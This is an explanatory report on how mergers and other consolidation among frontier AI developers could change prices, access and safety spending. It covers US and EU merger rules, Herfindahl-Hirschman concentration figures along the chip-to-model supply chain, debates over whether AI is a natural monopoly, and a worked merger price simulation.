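# How consolidation among frontier AI companies would affect access, prices and safety investment

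## What consolidation means in AI and how its effects are forecast

Consolidation is a fall in the number of independent decision-makers in a market. In artificial intelligence (AI), the most obvious form would be a merger between two companies that train models. Other forms include cloud companies' stakes in model developers, deals in which a large firm hires away a smaller rival's leaders, and agreements among competitors to act together. The economic questions are how consolidation affects what customers pay, who gets to use the strongest models, and how much developers spend on making those models safe.

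Economic reasoning supports conflicting forecasts of how consolidation would affect prices and safety. Fewer sellers usually means less pressure to hold prices down. But training a leading model has a large upfront cost, which a combined company would pay once instead of twice. The effect on safety is even harder to predict. A developer with fewer rivals can take longer to test a model before release, but it is also less likely to lose customers to a more careful competitor.

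### From chips to applications

AI reaches its users through a chain of suppliers. The chain starts with the specialised processors that train and run models. Nvidia designs most of them, AMD sells a competing line, Google and Amazon design their own, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes chips for all four. Cloud companies, the largest of which are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, buy the processors by the hundred thousand, install them in data centres and rent out the capacity. The industry uses the term "compute" for the chips, the data centres and the electricity that powers them.

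Frontier developers, or labs, use compute to train models at or near the highest capability available. In late 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead, followed by Meta, xAI and Chinese developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Some labs release open-weight models, which means they publish the trained parameters so that others can run the models. The chain ends with applications, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app, Microsoft's Copilot and the products of many smaller companies that pay to build on someone else's model.

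The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, adds training data as a separate segment. Its *Artificial Intelligence markets* finds strong competition among models but heavy concentration in cloud services and chips, where Nvidia had 90 per cent of the market for graphics processors in 2023. Several companies also work at more than one step in the chain. Google designs chips, rents out compute, trains models and sells applications, so it supplies some of the labs it competes with.

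### Five routes

A horizontal merger joins companies that sell competing products, such as two AI labs. In the United States, Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition, and companies must notify the government before closing most large deals. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, puts the main threshold for notification at $133.9 million, with further tests of company size for deals up to $535.5 million. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice share the reviews. They can also challenge a deal years after it closed, or one that never required notice. The FTC sued over Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, lost at trial in November 2025, and has appealed.

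A vertical tie links a supplier with its customer through ownership, a stake or a long contract. When a cloud company buys part of a lab, the number of labs stays the same, but the lab may no longer decide independently where it buys compute or through whom it sells. Rival labs risk foreclosure, in which the supplier refuses them an input they need or gives them a worse version. According to Chambers, buying even a small stake in a corporation can require notice to the agencies, but holdings of up to 10 per cent bought purely as an investment are exempt. Buying a stake in a partnership or limited liability company requires notice only if it confers control.

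Licence-and-hire deals, also called reverse acquihires, get much the same result as an acquisition without buying the company. The buyer hires the founders and core technical staff and takes a non-exclusive licence to the technology. According to Mondaq (2026), a publisher of legal commentary, many of these deals escape notification because the US rules cover purchases of voting securities, assets or interests in unincorporated businesses, but not a non-exclusive licence combined with job contracts. Nvidia's $20 billion arrangement with the chip start-up Groq has this form. So did Microsoft's deal with the lab Inflection, in which Microsoft hired almost all the staff, including the chief executive (Mayer Brown, *Antitrust At Scale*, 2026). The British competition authority treated that hiring as a merger and cleared it. The European Commission took no decision because the deal fell outside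 its jurisdiction. US agencies say they are watching such deals closely, but by late November 2026 they had taken no action against one.

Consolidation can also happen through exit. A lab may run out of money, or it may stop training frontier models and build applications on a competitor's models instead. Either way, there is one fewer independent developer and no transaction for an authority to review.

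In an agreement, the companies stay separate but commit to acting together, for example by sharing test results or delaying a release. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so whether an agreement is legal depends on what the companies agree to do and why. At the end of the Biden administration, the two agencies withdrew their general guidance on such collaborations, which they had issued in 2000. In February 2026 they opened a public inquiry into a replacement, which covers joint licensing and information sharing, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). Until the agencies issue new guidance, competitors planning a joint safety measure can rely only on the statutes and case law.

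### Price, access and safety investment

Price here means the cost of a token, or of a finished task, at constant quality. Tokens are the fragments of words that models read and write, and developers charge other businesses by the token. List prices alone can mislead because a more expensive model may do far more for the money, and a merged company could keep its price the same while letting the product get worse. The OECD's economists score models on common benchmarks, find the lowest price available for each level of quality, and track how it changes. Their index for language models fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026.

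The cost of a task can rise even as the price of a token falls. AI agents, which work through many steps on their own, use far more tokens per task than a chatbot answering one question, and the OECD warns that this may be raising the effective cost of using AI. If the price of a token falls by 80 per cent but a task takes ten times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much. A forecast should therefore state whether it concerns the price per token or the cost per task.

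Access means who may use which model, when, and on what terms. An analyst can measure each part by listing the customers or countries a lab admits, counting the days between a model's first outside use and its general release, and comparing limits on volume or permitted purposes. Access can shrink while prices fall, because a lab can charge less and still refuse to sell to some customers. The OECD points to selective access to the most capable models as a form of foreclosure that may favour large incumbents in cloud computing, operating systems, cybersecurity and finance.

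Safety investment is the money, staff, compute or delay that a developer uses to make its models less likely to cause harm. Delay counts because a lab that holds back a finished model for two months of testing gives up two months of revenue. A merger can raise safety investment per model while lowering it across the industry. If two labs each spend $100 million on the safety of one model, then merge and spend $150 million on the safety of a single model, industry spending falls by a quarter and spending per model rises by half. Which figure matters more depends on whether safety research carries over from one model to the next. Neither figure measures how much harm the spending prevents, since a lab can spend heavily on safety work that prevents very little.

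### Measuring concentration

Authorities usually begin with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the companies' squared percentage market shares. A market with a single seller scores 10,000 (100 squared), and a market of many tiny sellers scores close to zero. Squaring gives large companies extra weight. The table shows an invented market of five labs before and after the labs with 20 and 10 per cent shares merge.

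| Lab | Share before (%) | Squared | Share after (%) | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 900 | 30 | 900 |
| B | 25 | 625 | 25 | 625 |
| C | 20 | 400 | 30 (C and E) | 900 |
| D | 15 | 225 | 15 | 225 |
| E | 10 | 100 | – | – |
| HHI | | 2,250 | | 2,650 |

The merger adds 400 points, which is 2 × 20 × 10. A merger of companies with shares *a* and *b* always adds 2*ab*, because (*a* + *b*)² = *a*² + *b*² + 2*ab*.

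*Guideline 1* of the merger guidelines that the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission issued in December 2023 calls a market highly concentrated when its HHI exceeds 1,800. The agencies presume a merger illegal if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves the HHI above 1,800 or gives the merged company a market share above 30 per cent. The invented merger easily meets the first test but narrowly misses the second, because the new company holds exactly 30 per cent. The companies may rebut the presumption with evidence that competition would not suffer, but that evidence must be stronger the further the figures exceed the thresholds.

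From 2010 to 2023, the thresholds were higher: the presumption required an HHI above 2,500 and an increase of more than 200 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). A merger between two of six equal labs would produce an HHI of about 2,222, which triggers the presumption today but would not have done so under the 2010 thresholds. The agencies justify the return to the older, lower figures by "experience and evidence developed since" 2010, but they do not present that evidence in the guideline. The 30 per cent test comes from a 1963 Supreme Court decision on a bank merger that raised the HHI by roughly 600 points, far more than the 100 now required.

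The 2023 merger guidelines still apply in late 2026, despite the change of administration in January 2025. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told his staff in February 2025 that they "are in effect", and the agency still uses them. When it sued to stop Henkel, the maker of Loctite adhesives, from buying the rival brand Liquid Nails, the FTC alleged a level of concentration unlawful under both case law and the guidelines. A federal court blocked the purchase in August 2026. *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals* (Brown, 2026) reports an FTC lawyer's view that the guidelines help the agency judge AI deals because the field is so volatile.

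The guidelines do not bind judges. Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025) found that nearly all the written opinions citing them do so for propositions that earlier versions also contained. A presumption also has no effect until an agency brings a case, and in the first half of 2026, according to Mondaq, the US agencies cleared or declined to challenge a series of large technology and AI deals.

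In April 2026, the European Commission published a draft of its first new merger guidelines in two decades. The Business Times' *Europe rewrites merger playbook in bid to rival US, China* reported in early December that adoption was days away. The draft gives companies more room to argue that scale brings investment and innovation. It also contains an "innovation shield" for purchases of small innovative companies, but the shield does not cover start-up purchases by a market's largest firm or by a designated digital gatekeeper, according to The National Law Review's *European Commission Publishes Draft Revised Merger Guidelines* (2026).

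### What would have happened otherwise

The effect of a merger is the difference between what happens after it and what would have happened without it, which economists call the counterfactual. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, and comparing prices before and after a deal is a poor substitute in a market that changes as fast as AI.

A merger can make AI services more expensive than they would otherwise have been even while prices keep falling. The OECD's index of quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 per cent in 27 months, which means that prices roughly halved every year. Suppose a merger slowed the decline to 40 per cent a year. A customer who used to pay $100 would pay $60 a year later and might conclude that the merger had done no harm. Without the merger the price would have been $50, so the merger made the service 20 per cent more expensive.

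Companies that want to buy another company have good reason to predict a bad outcome without the deal, typically that the target will collapse. US law accepts this argument, known as the failing-firm defence, only if the target faces a grave probability of failure, has little or no prospect of reorganising in bankruptcy, and has no other available buyer that would do less damage to competition. A hospital sale described in Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) shows why the last condition matters. Fairfield Medical Center in Ohio, which lost more than $37 million in 2025, agreed to sell itself to a local competitor, OhioHealth. The FTC doubted that the hospital had searched properly for other buyers and asked it to look again. The OhioHealth deal fell through, other bidders came forward, and in September 2026 a hospital system with no hospital in the surrounding area announced that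 it would buy Fairfield. The proper comparison was between two buyers, although the first deal had been presented as a choice between OhioHealth and closure. The sale of an AI lab that was short of cash would raise the same question of who else might buy it.

### Three ways to forecast

Market structure analysis infers the likely effect from the number and size of the competitors. Agencies and courts like it because it needs only market shares. Its main weakness is that someone must first define the market. If, in the five-lab example, customers regard open-weight models as good substitutes and many small suppliers of such models handle half of all use, every lab's share halves. The merger of C and E then adds 2 × 10 × 5, or 100 points, which does not exceed the 100-point threshold, and the HHI is far below 1,800. The presumption no longer applies, although the two companies and their products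 are the same.

Competition authorities do disagree in this way. In February 2026 the Justice Department cleared the merger of the picture libraries Getty Images and Shutterstock without conditions, partly because it saw AI image generators as growing competition for both. The British authority approved it three months later on condition that Shutterstock's editorial business be sold. Market shares are also a poor measure of small companies with large prospects. If a lab with 20 per cent of the market buys a start-up with 2 per cent, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index rises by only 80 points, however good the start-up's next model would have been.

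Merger simulation estimates how much a merger would change prices. The analyst estimates how customers respond to prices, assumes a way in which sellers compete (usually that each sets its most profitable price), and recalculates prices with two of the sellers under one owner. Suppose lab C raises its price and loses 100 customers, of whom 30 go to lab E, a share economists call the diversion ratio. If E earns $40 on each customer after the cost of serving them, it gains $1,200. If C and E merge, that $1,200 stays within the merged company, so a price rise that would have lost money before may become profitable. The forecast is only as reliable as its assumptions. Most simulations hold the products and the list of competitors fixed while prices adjust, but the OECD finds that an AI model typically stays among the best offers for only a few months. A basic simulation also leaves out access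 and safety unless the analyst adds them.

The remaining method is to look at what happened to prices, investment or accidents in industries that have already consolidated. It measures actual outcomes and can cover effects, such as those on safety, that are hard to include in a demand model. The evidence is skewed, however, because authorities tend to block the mergers they expect to do the most harm, and the effects of blocked mergers can't be observed. The greater difficulty is that a finding about hospitals or disk drives applies to AI only if the same mechanism operates in AI, and an industry whose product changed little from year to year is a doubtful guide to one in which quality-adjusted prices halve annually.

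## How concentrated the AI industry is, from chips to models

The AI supply chain becomes more concentrated further from the user. The economist Akimitsu, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), compared its steps using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score. The figure for models comes from OpenRouter, a service that routes software developers' requests to many companies' models. Most of the others come from the market research firms Synergy (cloud computing), Counterpoint (memory chips) and TrendForce (packaging).

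| Step | HHI | Equal-sized companies | Largest share | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | 1,149 | 8.7 | 19% | OpenRouter, 20 July 2026 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 | 63% (top three together) | Synergy, 2025 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 | 57% | Counterpoint, 2025 |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 | 90% | TrendForce, 2025 |
| Leading-edge lithography | 10,000 | 1.0 | 100% | Only one maker exists |

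SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all the high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. TSMC does about 90 per cent of the advanced packaging that joins the two, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Akimitsu gives no Herfindahl-Hirschman index (the sum of squared market shares) for AI processors, but one company supplies about 86 per cent of them, and that share alone would contribute about 7,400 points.

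All these scores are minimums, because Akimitsu squares only the shares that a source lists individually and treats the remaining companies as negligibly small. Models and cloud computing both score below 1,800, the US threshold for a highly concentrated market. But cloud computing would exceed the threshold on the OECD's estimate that the three largest providers held 74 per cent of the market in 2023, compared with Akimitsu's 63 per cent. Three companies with a combined 74 per cent produce an index of at least 1,825. Neither estimate is specific to the data centres that train AI models.

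### Counting by company and by country

Akimitsu reports two further scores for models, about 490 by company and 5,539 by country. Both are based on the number of model releases in a database kept by the research group Epoch AI, so a model that almost nobody uses counts as much as one with millions of users. Much of the gap between the scores arises because the company score squares each developer's share separately, while the country score first adds up the shares of all the developers in a country, which can only raise the total. Ten labs with equal shares, five American and five Chinese, would score 1,000 by company and 5,000 by country.

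The 5,539 figure is also based on only 23 models from the first seven months of 2026. In 2025, the last full year, Chinese developers released 79 of the 164 models in the sample and American developers released 68, which gives a country score of a little over 4,000. The company score is more relevant to prices, since OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers even though both are American. The country score matters more for access, because if the US government restricted exports of American models, foreign customers would have to find most of their alternatives in China.

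### Which models, which customers, and whose money

The score of 1,149 is based on one day of traffic on one platform. Chinese open-weight models handled about 66 per cent of that traffic, and the data exclude people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly. Other reasonable definitions of the market give much higher scores.

A market's Herfindahl-Hirschman index can't fall below 10,000 divided by the number of sellers, so the minimum is 2,000 with five sellers, 2,500 with four and 3,333 with three. If the market includes only the strongest models, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the only sellers, it is highly concentrated whatever their exact shares. It is harder to determine whether the market should be defined that narrowly, because that depends on how many of their customers would accept a cheaper or slightly older model if prices rose.

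Restricting the market to business customers also raises the index. Menlo Ventures (2025), an investment firm, surveyed companies about the models they used in production in mid-2025. Anthropic had 32 per cent, OpenAI 25, Google 20, Meta 9 and DeepSeek 1, which gives an index of at least 2,131. Measuring shares by spending gives a higher index still. In a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a survey of 100 chief information officers at very large companies, OpenAI had about 56 per cent of spending on models. The officers expected OpenAI to have 53 per cent in 2026 and Anthropic and Google 18 each, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*. Those shares give an index of at least 3,457.

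Menlo has invested in Anthropic and a16z in OpenAI, and each firm's survey found that the company it invested in was leading. Both surveys could still be right, since one measured usage and the other measured spending.

Ramp, which sells corporate cards and bill payment rather than AI models, is a more neutral source. Its June update, *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026), covers more than 70,000 US businesses, of which 41.0 per cent paid Anthropic and 39.5 per cent paid OpenAI. These percentages are not market shares, because many companies pay more than one provider and, as The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* points out, Ramp records which providers a company pays but not how much it uses or spends. In January, according to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026), 35.9 per cent of businesses paid OpenAI, 19.5 per cent paid Anthropic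 and 4.5 per cent paid Google. Sixteen per cent paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, twice the share of a year earlier, according to Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist.

The January data give an index of about 4,700 if each paying relationship counts as one unit and those three labs are the whole market. That is probably too high, because it leaves out all smaller vendors and may miss customers who get Gemini as part of Google's office software. But it would take many small vendors to bring the index close to 1,149.

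Usage and revenue shares differ mainly because prices vary so much. If Chinese models sold for a tenth of the price of American ones, their 66 per cent of OpenRouter traffic, against 33 per cent for American models, would bring in only about 17 per cent of the two groups' revenue. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* also found no sign that the cheaper models had hurt business adoption of OpenAI or Anthropic.

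Measured concentration also depends on which company is credited with a sale. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reports that at the end of 2023 OpenAI took 39 per cent of spending on generative AI and Microsoft, which was selling OpenAI's models, took another 30 per cent. Together they contribute 2,421 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index if counted as two companies and 4,761 if counted as one.

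The choice of market definition affects how concentrated a merger would leave the market more than whether US law would presume the merger illegal. The largest developer on OpenRouter has 19 per cent of traffic, and no other reaches 16. If the runner-up is close to 16, a merger of the two would leave the index at about 1,750, just under the threshold, but their combined share of nearly 35 per cent would still trigger the US presumption of illegality. Using Menlo's market shares, a merger of Anthropic and OpenAI would add 1,600 points and take the index above 3,700.

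### How long a lead lasts

Market share at a single date is a poor guide to how secure a leader is. By Menlo's figures, OpenAI's share of business usage fell from half at the end of 2023 to a quarter by mid-2025. The OECD has studied the same instability using prices and test scores, which are easier to observe than market shares.

OECD economists collect the prices that cloud companies publish for each model and match them with results on public tests. The OECD's *AIKoD data* describes the method. The price of a text model is three-quarters of the price per token read plus one-quarter of the price per token written, adjusted for hidden reasoning where companies charge for it. A model without hidden reasoning that costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million tokens written counts as $4. If several cloud companies offer the same model, the economists average their prices. Quality is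 a weighted average of scores on tests of differing difficulty, including graduate-level questions, unfamiliar tasks and users' preferences.

The frontier in a given month consists of the models that no cheaper model matches or beats in quality. Suppose model A scores 60 and costs $4, model B scores 50 and costs $1, and model C scores 50 and costs $2. A and B are on the frontier, and C is not, because B matches it for half the price. If a new model scores 62 and costs $3, A drops off.

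*Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* (André, Bétin and colleagues, 2025) found that on average 30 per cent of the models on the frontier were replaced by better or cheaper ones every month. Five or six developers took turns there, with around ten others close behind. The OECD's June 2026 update again found that a place on the frontier lasts only a few months, and that the number of developers to reach it had risen from two to eight in three years. The number of companies developing language models grew from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. Using 2025 usage data, tmychow calculated in *The Intelligence Consolidation* that the median model stayed among OpenRouter's five most used for three weeks.

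Part of this turnover comes from labs replacing their own products. Korinek and Vipra note that OpenAI updated GPT-4 six times in less than 18 months. Each update could push its predecessor off the frontier without any rival gaining. The frontier also includes cheap models of modest quality, so the eight developers on it do not necessarily all make the strongest models. The data omit negotiated discounts and under-represent some countries, including China.

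The evidence suggests that a merged lab could not raise prices and keep them high for long, because a rival would probably have a better offer within months. That protection would be weaker if the merging labs were two that regularly overtake each other, since each would lose the competitor that forced it to improve. Rapid changes in the lead among eight developers also don't show how often the lead would change among three.

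### Why scale could leave room for few

Korinek and Vipra described fierce competition in the model market in September 2024, when 14 companies had surpassed the original GPT-4, which had been well ahead of every other model a year earlier. But they argued that the economics of the technology push the market towards fewer companies over time. Their argument rests on several premises, some better supported than others.

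Training a model is a large fixed cost, while answering one more question costs little, so a lab's average cost falls as it sells more. If training costs *F*, serving a unit costs *c* and a lab sells *q* units, its average cost is *F*/*q* + *c*. Suppose two labs each spend $1 billion on training and $2 to serve each million tokens. If one sells 100 million units of a million tokens, its average cost is $12 a unit. If the other sells ten times as many, its average cost is $3, and it can charge a price that would bankrupt the smaller lab.

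Economies of scope make this stronger. The same model can edit text, check code and answer medical questions, so a lab spreads the training cost across many industries and adapts the model to each for much less. A specialist that trained its own model from scratch for one industry would have to recover the whole cost from that industry.

Fixed costs are also growing. Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that spending on compute for leading models rose by a factor of about 3.1 a year over 15 years. If *M* is everything customers pay for models minus the cost of serving them, and each lab must spend *F*, the market can support at most *M*/*F* labs. If *M* is $60 billion and *F* is $10 billion, the maximum is six. If *F* then triples while *M* only doubles, it falls to four. Korinek and Vipra accept that the market is growing too, and say it is unclear whether investment requirements or expected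 profits will rise faster. The argument for concentration is weakest here, because the number of labs can hold steady even if the rest of the argument is true.

They add that newcomers struggle to get the inputs. Advanced chips are scarce, large technology companies own much of the best unpublished data, and experienced researchers prefer to work where there is plenty of compute, so a new lab has to pay them more.

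A lead may also reinforce itself. Users tend to stay with the product they know, and their conversations provide some training data. Korinek and Vipra say this feedback from user data matters for AI models, as it does for digital platforms such as social media, although it is not the main source of better quality. Other network effects are much weaker than on those platforms, since one ChatGPT user gains little when others join. Korinek and Vipra also describe an intelligence feedback loop, which the platforms did not have, in which a lab with better internal models can use them to build the next generation sooner and extend its lead.

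The fierce competition of 2024 is consistent with this concentration. Observers at the time thought labs' prices barely covered the cost of serving users, which would leave nothing to pay for training, and someone would have to absorb the loss. Korinek and Vipra point to the digital platforms of the early 2000s, where years of entry and heavy losses ended in a shake-out. They think the rising cost of competing helped cause the 2024 deals in which Inflection, Adept and Character.ai lost their leading staff.

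### The case that AI is not a natural monopoly

Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a law professor, reject this forecast in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026). A natural monopoly is an industry in which one company can supply the whole market more cheaply than two could, as with a railway line between two towns. Goldstein and Salib agree that training is expensive and answering questions is cheap, but they argue that the fixed cost of training has to be compared with demand. They put the cost of training GPT-5 at perhaps $1 billion, the yearly cost of serving OpenAI's users at around $5 billion and the company's expected 2025 revenue at more than $13 billion. After serving costs, OpenAI's revenue alone would pay for about eight such training runs.

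That comparison understates the fixed cost. Korinek and Vipra warn that estimates of training cost usually cover only the final run and leave out the experiments before it. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that frontier labs lose a great deal of money, which they attribute to investment in research and growth. But a place on the price-quality frontier lasts a few months, so a lab has to keep investing to remain a frontier lab, which makes the research budget as much a cost of being in the market as the training run.

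Their argument is stronger for fast followers. By an estimate they cite, the cost of training a model to a given level halves roughly every eight months, so after two years it is about an eighth of what it was. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. DeepSeek reported spending a little over $5 million on V3, a better model that came out less than two years later, although that figure also omits earlier research. A lab can therefore charge a monopoly price only for capabilities that its newest model has and no open-weight model does. This makes a lasting monopoly over last year's capabilities very unlikely, but it helps customers less if they need the newest ones.

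Goldstein and Salib also dismiss the idea that user data will entrench the leaders. Since late 2024, labs have improved their models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. The scarce resource is well-designed problems, which a lab can write without having any users. Korinek and Vipra give user data more weight, but they do not regard it as the main source of improvement either. An intelligence feedback loop, in which the leading lab's own models speed up its research, could do more to entrench the leader. A follower six months behind is a serious competitor if little changes in six months, but such a loop could make the same delay a much larger disadvantage.

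Goldstein and Salib's most unusual claim is that some market power may do good. They draw on the work of Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics. Companies have little reason to invent if they expect rivals to copy them immediately or if they have no rivals, so innovation should peak somewhere in between. Goldstein and Salib suggest that AI may already be near that peak. About four labs compete at the frontier, and they can earn high profits for a few months before cheaper followers take those profits away, which forces the labs to invent again. As evidence, Goldstein and Salib cite quickly improving models and falling prices, such as the drop in the price of OpenAI's top model from $10 to $1.25 per million input tokens within 2025. They conclude that the best policy towards market power in AI, if it appears, may be to do nothing for now.

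The evidence shows that an industry with about four leading labs can innovate quickly. It doesn't show that four is better than six, because there is no comparable industry with six, and money and compute also increased enormously over the same years. Goldstein and Salib argue against price regulation and state-run alternatives, but their argument doesn't support letting the leading labs merge. If four is close to the best number, a drop to two would leave companies with too little competition to push them to innovate.

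### What would leave two or three developers

The number of frontier labs the market can support depends on the ratio of gross profit to fixed cost. If training costs triple each year, the market must triple too to support the same number of labs. Recent data on business spending are mixed. In June 2026 Ramp reported that the heaviest 1 per cent of spenders had increased their AI spending per employee by 14.1 per cent in a month, which would be an almost fivefold increase over a year. Kharazian (2026) later reported in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that AI spending among Ramp's customers rose only 1.65 per cent in October, which compounds to about 22 per cent a year. A single month doesn't establish a trend, and the two figures cover different groups of companies. But if growth settled near the October rate while training costs kept tripling, the number of labs that customers could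 pay for would shrink very quickly.

The chip industry has gone through something similar, but more slowly. The cost of a chip factory doubled about every four years, according to tmychow. In the early 2000s, 26 manufacturers could make one generation of chips, but by 2020 only three could make the most advanced generation. Most of the 26 stopped making the most advanced chips because they could no longer afford the next factory. Spending on AI training that grows 3.1-fold a year would rise about 90-fold in four years.

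Investors can delay consolidation by covering AI companies' losses. In 2025 tmychow estimated that a leading training run in 2028 would cost about $19 billion, 300 times as much as GPT-4's. A data centre is useful for about four years and a run occupies it for about three months, so the owner can spread its cost over 16 runs. That implies the data centre would cost $304 billion to build, or half that under more favourable assumptions about construction costs. tmychow doubted that the large technology companies would risk their businesses to keep several labs running.

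The five largest US technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and the OECD cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026, an average of $132 billion each. Among the independent labs, OpenAI announced a $110 billion funding round in February 2026 and Anthropic announced one of $30 billion. The number of frontier developers would be much more likely to fall to two or three if investors became less willing to fund them while training costs were still rising, because labs without a profitable parent company would run short of money first.

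Much of that money comes from companies that sell compute, including Amazon and Nvidia, so the supply of capital and the supply of compute are linked. Akimitsu's analysis of costs helps show how a supplier could determine the number of labs. When an input's price rises, the buyer's unit cost rises in proportion to the input's share of that cost. Gallium is such a small part of a chip's cost that even a large price rise barely matters, and the danger is a shortage. Compute, by contrast, is a large part of what a lab spends. If it makes up 60 per cent of costs, a 20 per cent price rise adds 12 per cent to the total. A lab that can't get enough compute at any price can't train a competitive model.

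Labs that rent their compute face both risks, whereas Google designs its own chips and owns its data centres. In a shortage, the cloud companies would have to choose between renting capacity to independent labs and keeping it for their own models. If they kept it, an independent lab could be forced out of the market while it still had paying customers.

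## A simulated merger of two frontier model sellers

A lab that runs short of compute or money might sell itself to a competitor instead of closing. Merger simulation gives a first estimate of what customers would then pay. It requires the cost of serving each product, which labs seldom publish. Werden (1997), in *Simulating the Effects of Differentiated Products Mergers*, explains how to infer those costs by assuming that the prices seen before the merger were the most profitable ones. Analysts usually assume Bertrand competition, in which each company takes its rivals' prices as given.

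A full simulation needs detailed sales data, but for two equal sellers with one product each, the margin and the diversion ratio are enough for a rough forecast.

### Recovering lost customers

Suppose labs A and B each sell 1,000 units a day, where a unit is a million tokens. Each charges $10 for a unit that costs $5 to serve, a margin of 50 per cent. If either lab raises its price, 20 of every 100 units it loses go to the other lab, so the diversion ratio is 20 per cent. The other 80 go to Google or an open-weight model, or are no longer bought.

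If $10 is the most profitable price for each lab on its own, a 1 per cent price rise must cut its sales by 2 per cent, a price elasticity of two. An extra 10 cents on 1,000 units would bring in $100, but losing 20 units that each made $5 in profit would cost $100, so a small price change in either direction would not raise the lab's profit.

Suppose A raises its price by 5 per cent, to $10.50, and loses 100 units. It earns $5.50 on each of the remaining 900, or $4,950, which is $50 less than before. An independent A would therefore keep its price at $10. But 20 of the lost units go to B, where they earn $5 each. If A and B have merged, the merged company keeps that $100 and earns $50 more than it did before the price increase.

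The same reasoning applies to B's price. If both prices rise by *x* dollars and demand follows a straight line, each lab loses 200*x* units and gets 40*x* back from its partner's lost customers. Its profit is (5 + *x*)(1,000 − 160*x*), which peaks when *x* is 0.625. The price rises 6.25 per cent to $10.625, and each lab's sales fall by a tenth. Each lab's remaining customers pay about $562 a day more, but the profit from its product rises by only about $62 a day because most of the extra revenue replaces profit from the customers who left. Rivals such as Google would probably raise their prices a little too, since they would gain some of those customers, and that would let the merged company raise its own prices somewhat further.

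Werden argues for simulation using a court case that also involved an elasticity of two. An expert for Kodak estimated this figure for the company's colour film and testified that Kodak therefore had no market power, without explaining the inference in his direct testimony. The court accepted his judgment. In the model above, an elasticity of two means a price of twice the cost, and a simulation would have shown the judge this.

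### Why the shape of demand matters

With straight-line demand, two equal sellers that merge raise their prices by *mD*/(2(1 − *D*)) as a share of the original price, where *m* is the margin and *D* the diversion ratio. For each unit one seller loses by raising its price, its partner earns *mD* of the price on customers who switch to it. Here that is 10 per cent, or $1. Dividing by 1 − *D* allows for both prices rising together, which takes the figure to $1.25. This is then halved because, with straight-line demand, customers become more sensitive to price as it rises. Each extra dollar on the price lowers the most profitable markup by a dollar, so the company stops halfway, at an increase of 62.5 cents.

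The alternative is to assume that elasticity stays at two at every price. If both prices rise by 1 per cent, each lab then loses only 1.6 per cent of its sales, because a fifth of the customers who leave one lab switch to the other. The most profitable margin is one divided by the elasticity. For the merged company that is 1/1.6, or 62.5 per cent, so a product that costs $5 to serve sells for $13.33. The formula for the price rise is *mD*/(1 − *m* − *D*), which gives 33 per cent, more than five times the first forecast.

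Both assumptions fit everything observed so far, since both give sales of 1,000 units at $10 and the same response to a small price change. They give different results at prices no lab has yet charged. At $13.33, each lab loses more than half its sales under straight-line demand and 37 per cent under constant elasticity. Choosing between them requires evidence of how customers responded to large price rises, and such evidence is rare.

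The economist Carl Shapiro published both formulas in 1996. As Werden notes, Shapiro also showed that assuming constant elasticity when demand is a straight line can produce a forecast many times too high. Werden also objects to straight-line demand, because it often leads a simulation to predict negative sales. He starts with the logit model, in which each customer picks the product with the greatest value to them, and customers who leave one product switch to the others in proportion to market share.

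### The cost-saving defence

Merging companies often argue that lower costs will outweigh their greater power over prices. A lower cost per unit gives the merged company a reason to charge less, and the saving needed to prevent a price rise is easier to calculate than the price rise itself. At the old price of $10, the merged company wants a markup of $5/0.8, or $6.25. It gets that markup if its unit cost falls from $5 to $3.75, a cut of 25 per cent. The general formula for this cut, as a fraction of the original unit cost, is *mD*/((1 − *m*)(1 − *D*)).

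Werden (1996), in *A Robust Test for Consumer Welfare Enhancing Mergers*, showed that this calculation needs no assumption about the shape of demand, because if the price does not move, how customers would behave at other prices does not matter. Farrell and Shapiro later drew on the result for a quick test of whether a merger creates upward pressure on prices. They offered the test as an alternative to market shares, which they think can mislead when products differ.

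Only the cost of serving one more unit counts towards the 25 per cent. If the merger spares the two labs a duplicate $1 billion training run, $10.625 is still the most profitable price, because the training bill doesn't depend on how many tokens the company sells. The saving could still help customers by keeping a failing lab's model on sale or paying for a better one, but the formula includes neither effect.

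The labs would also have to show that they couldn't have achieved the saving separately. If serving costs fell as fast as the OECD's index of quality-adjusted prices, they dropped by 25 per cent about every five months without any merger. At that rate, a merged lab that cut its costs by 25 per cent in its first year would probably have done worse than two independent labs. The required saving grows with the margin, reaching 37.5 per cent at a margin of 60 per cent, so the defence is hardest to make for products that are cheap to serve.

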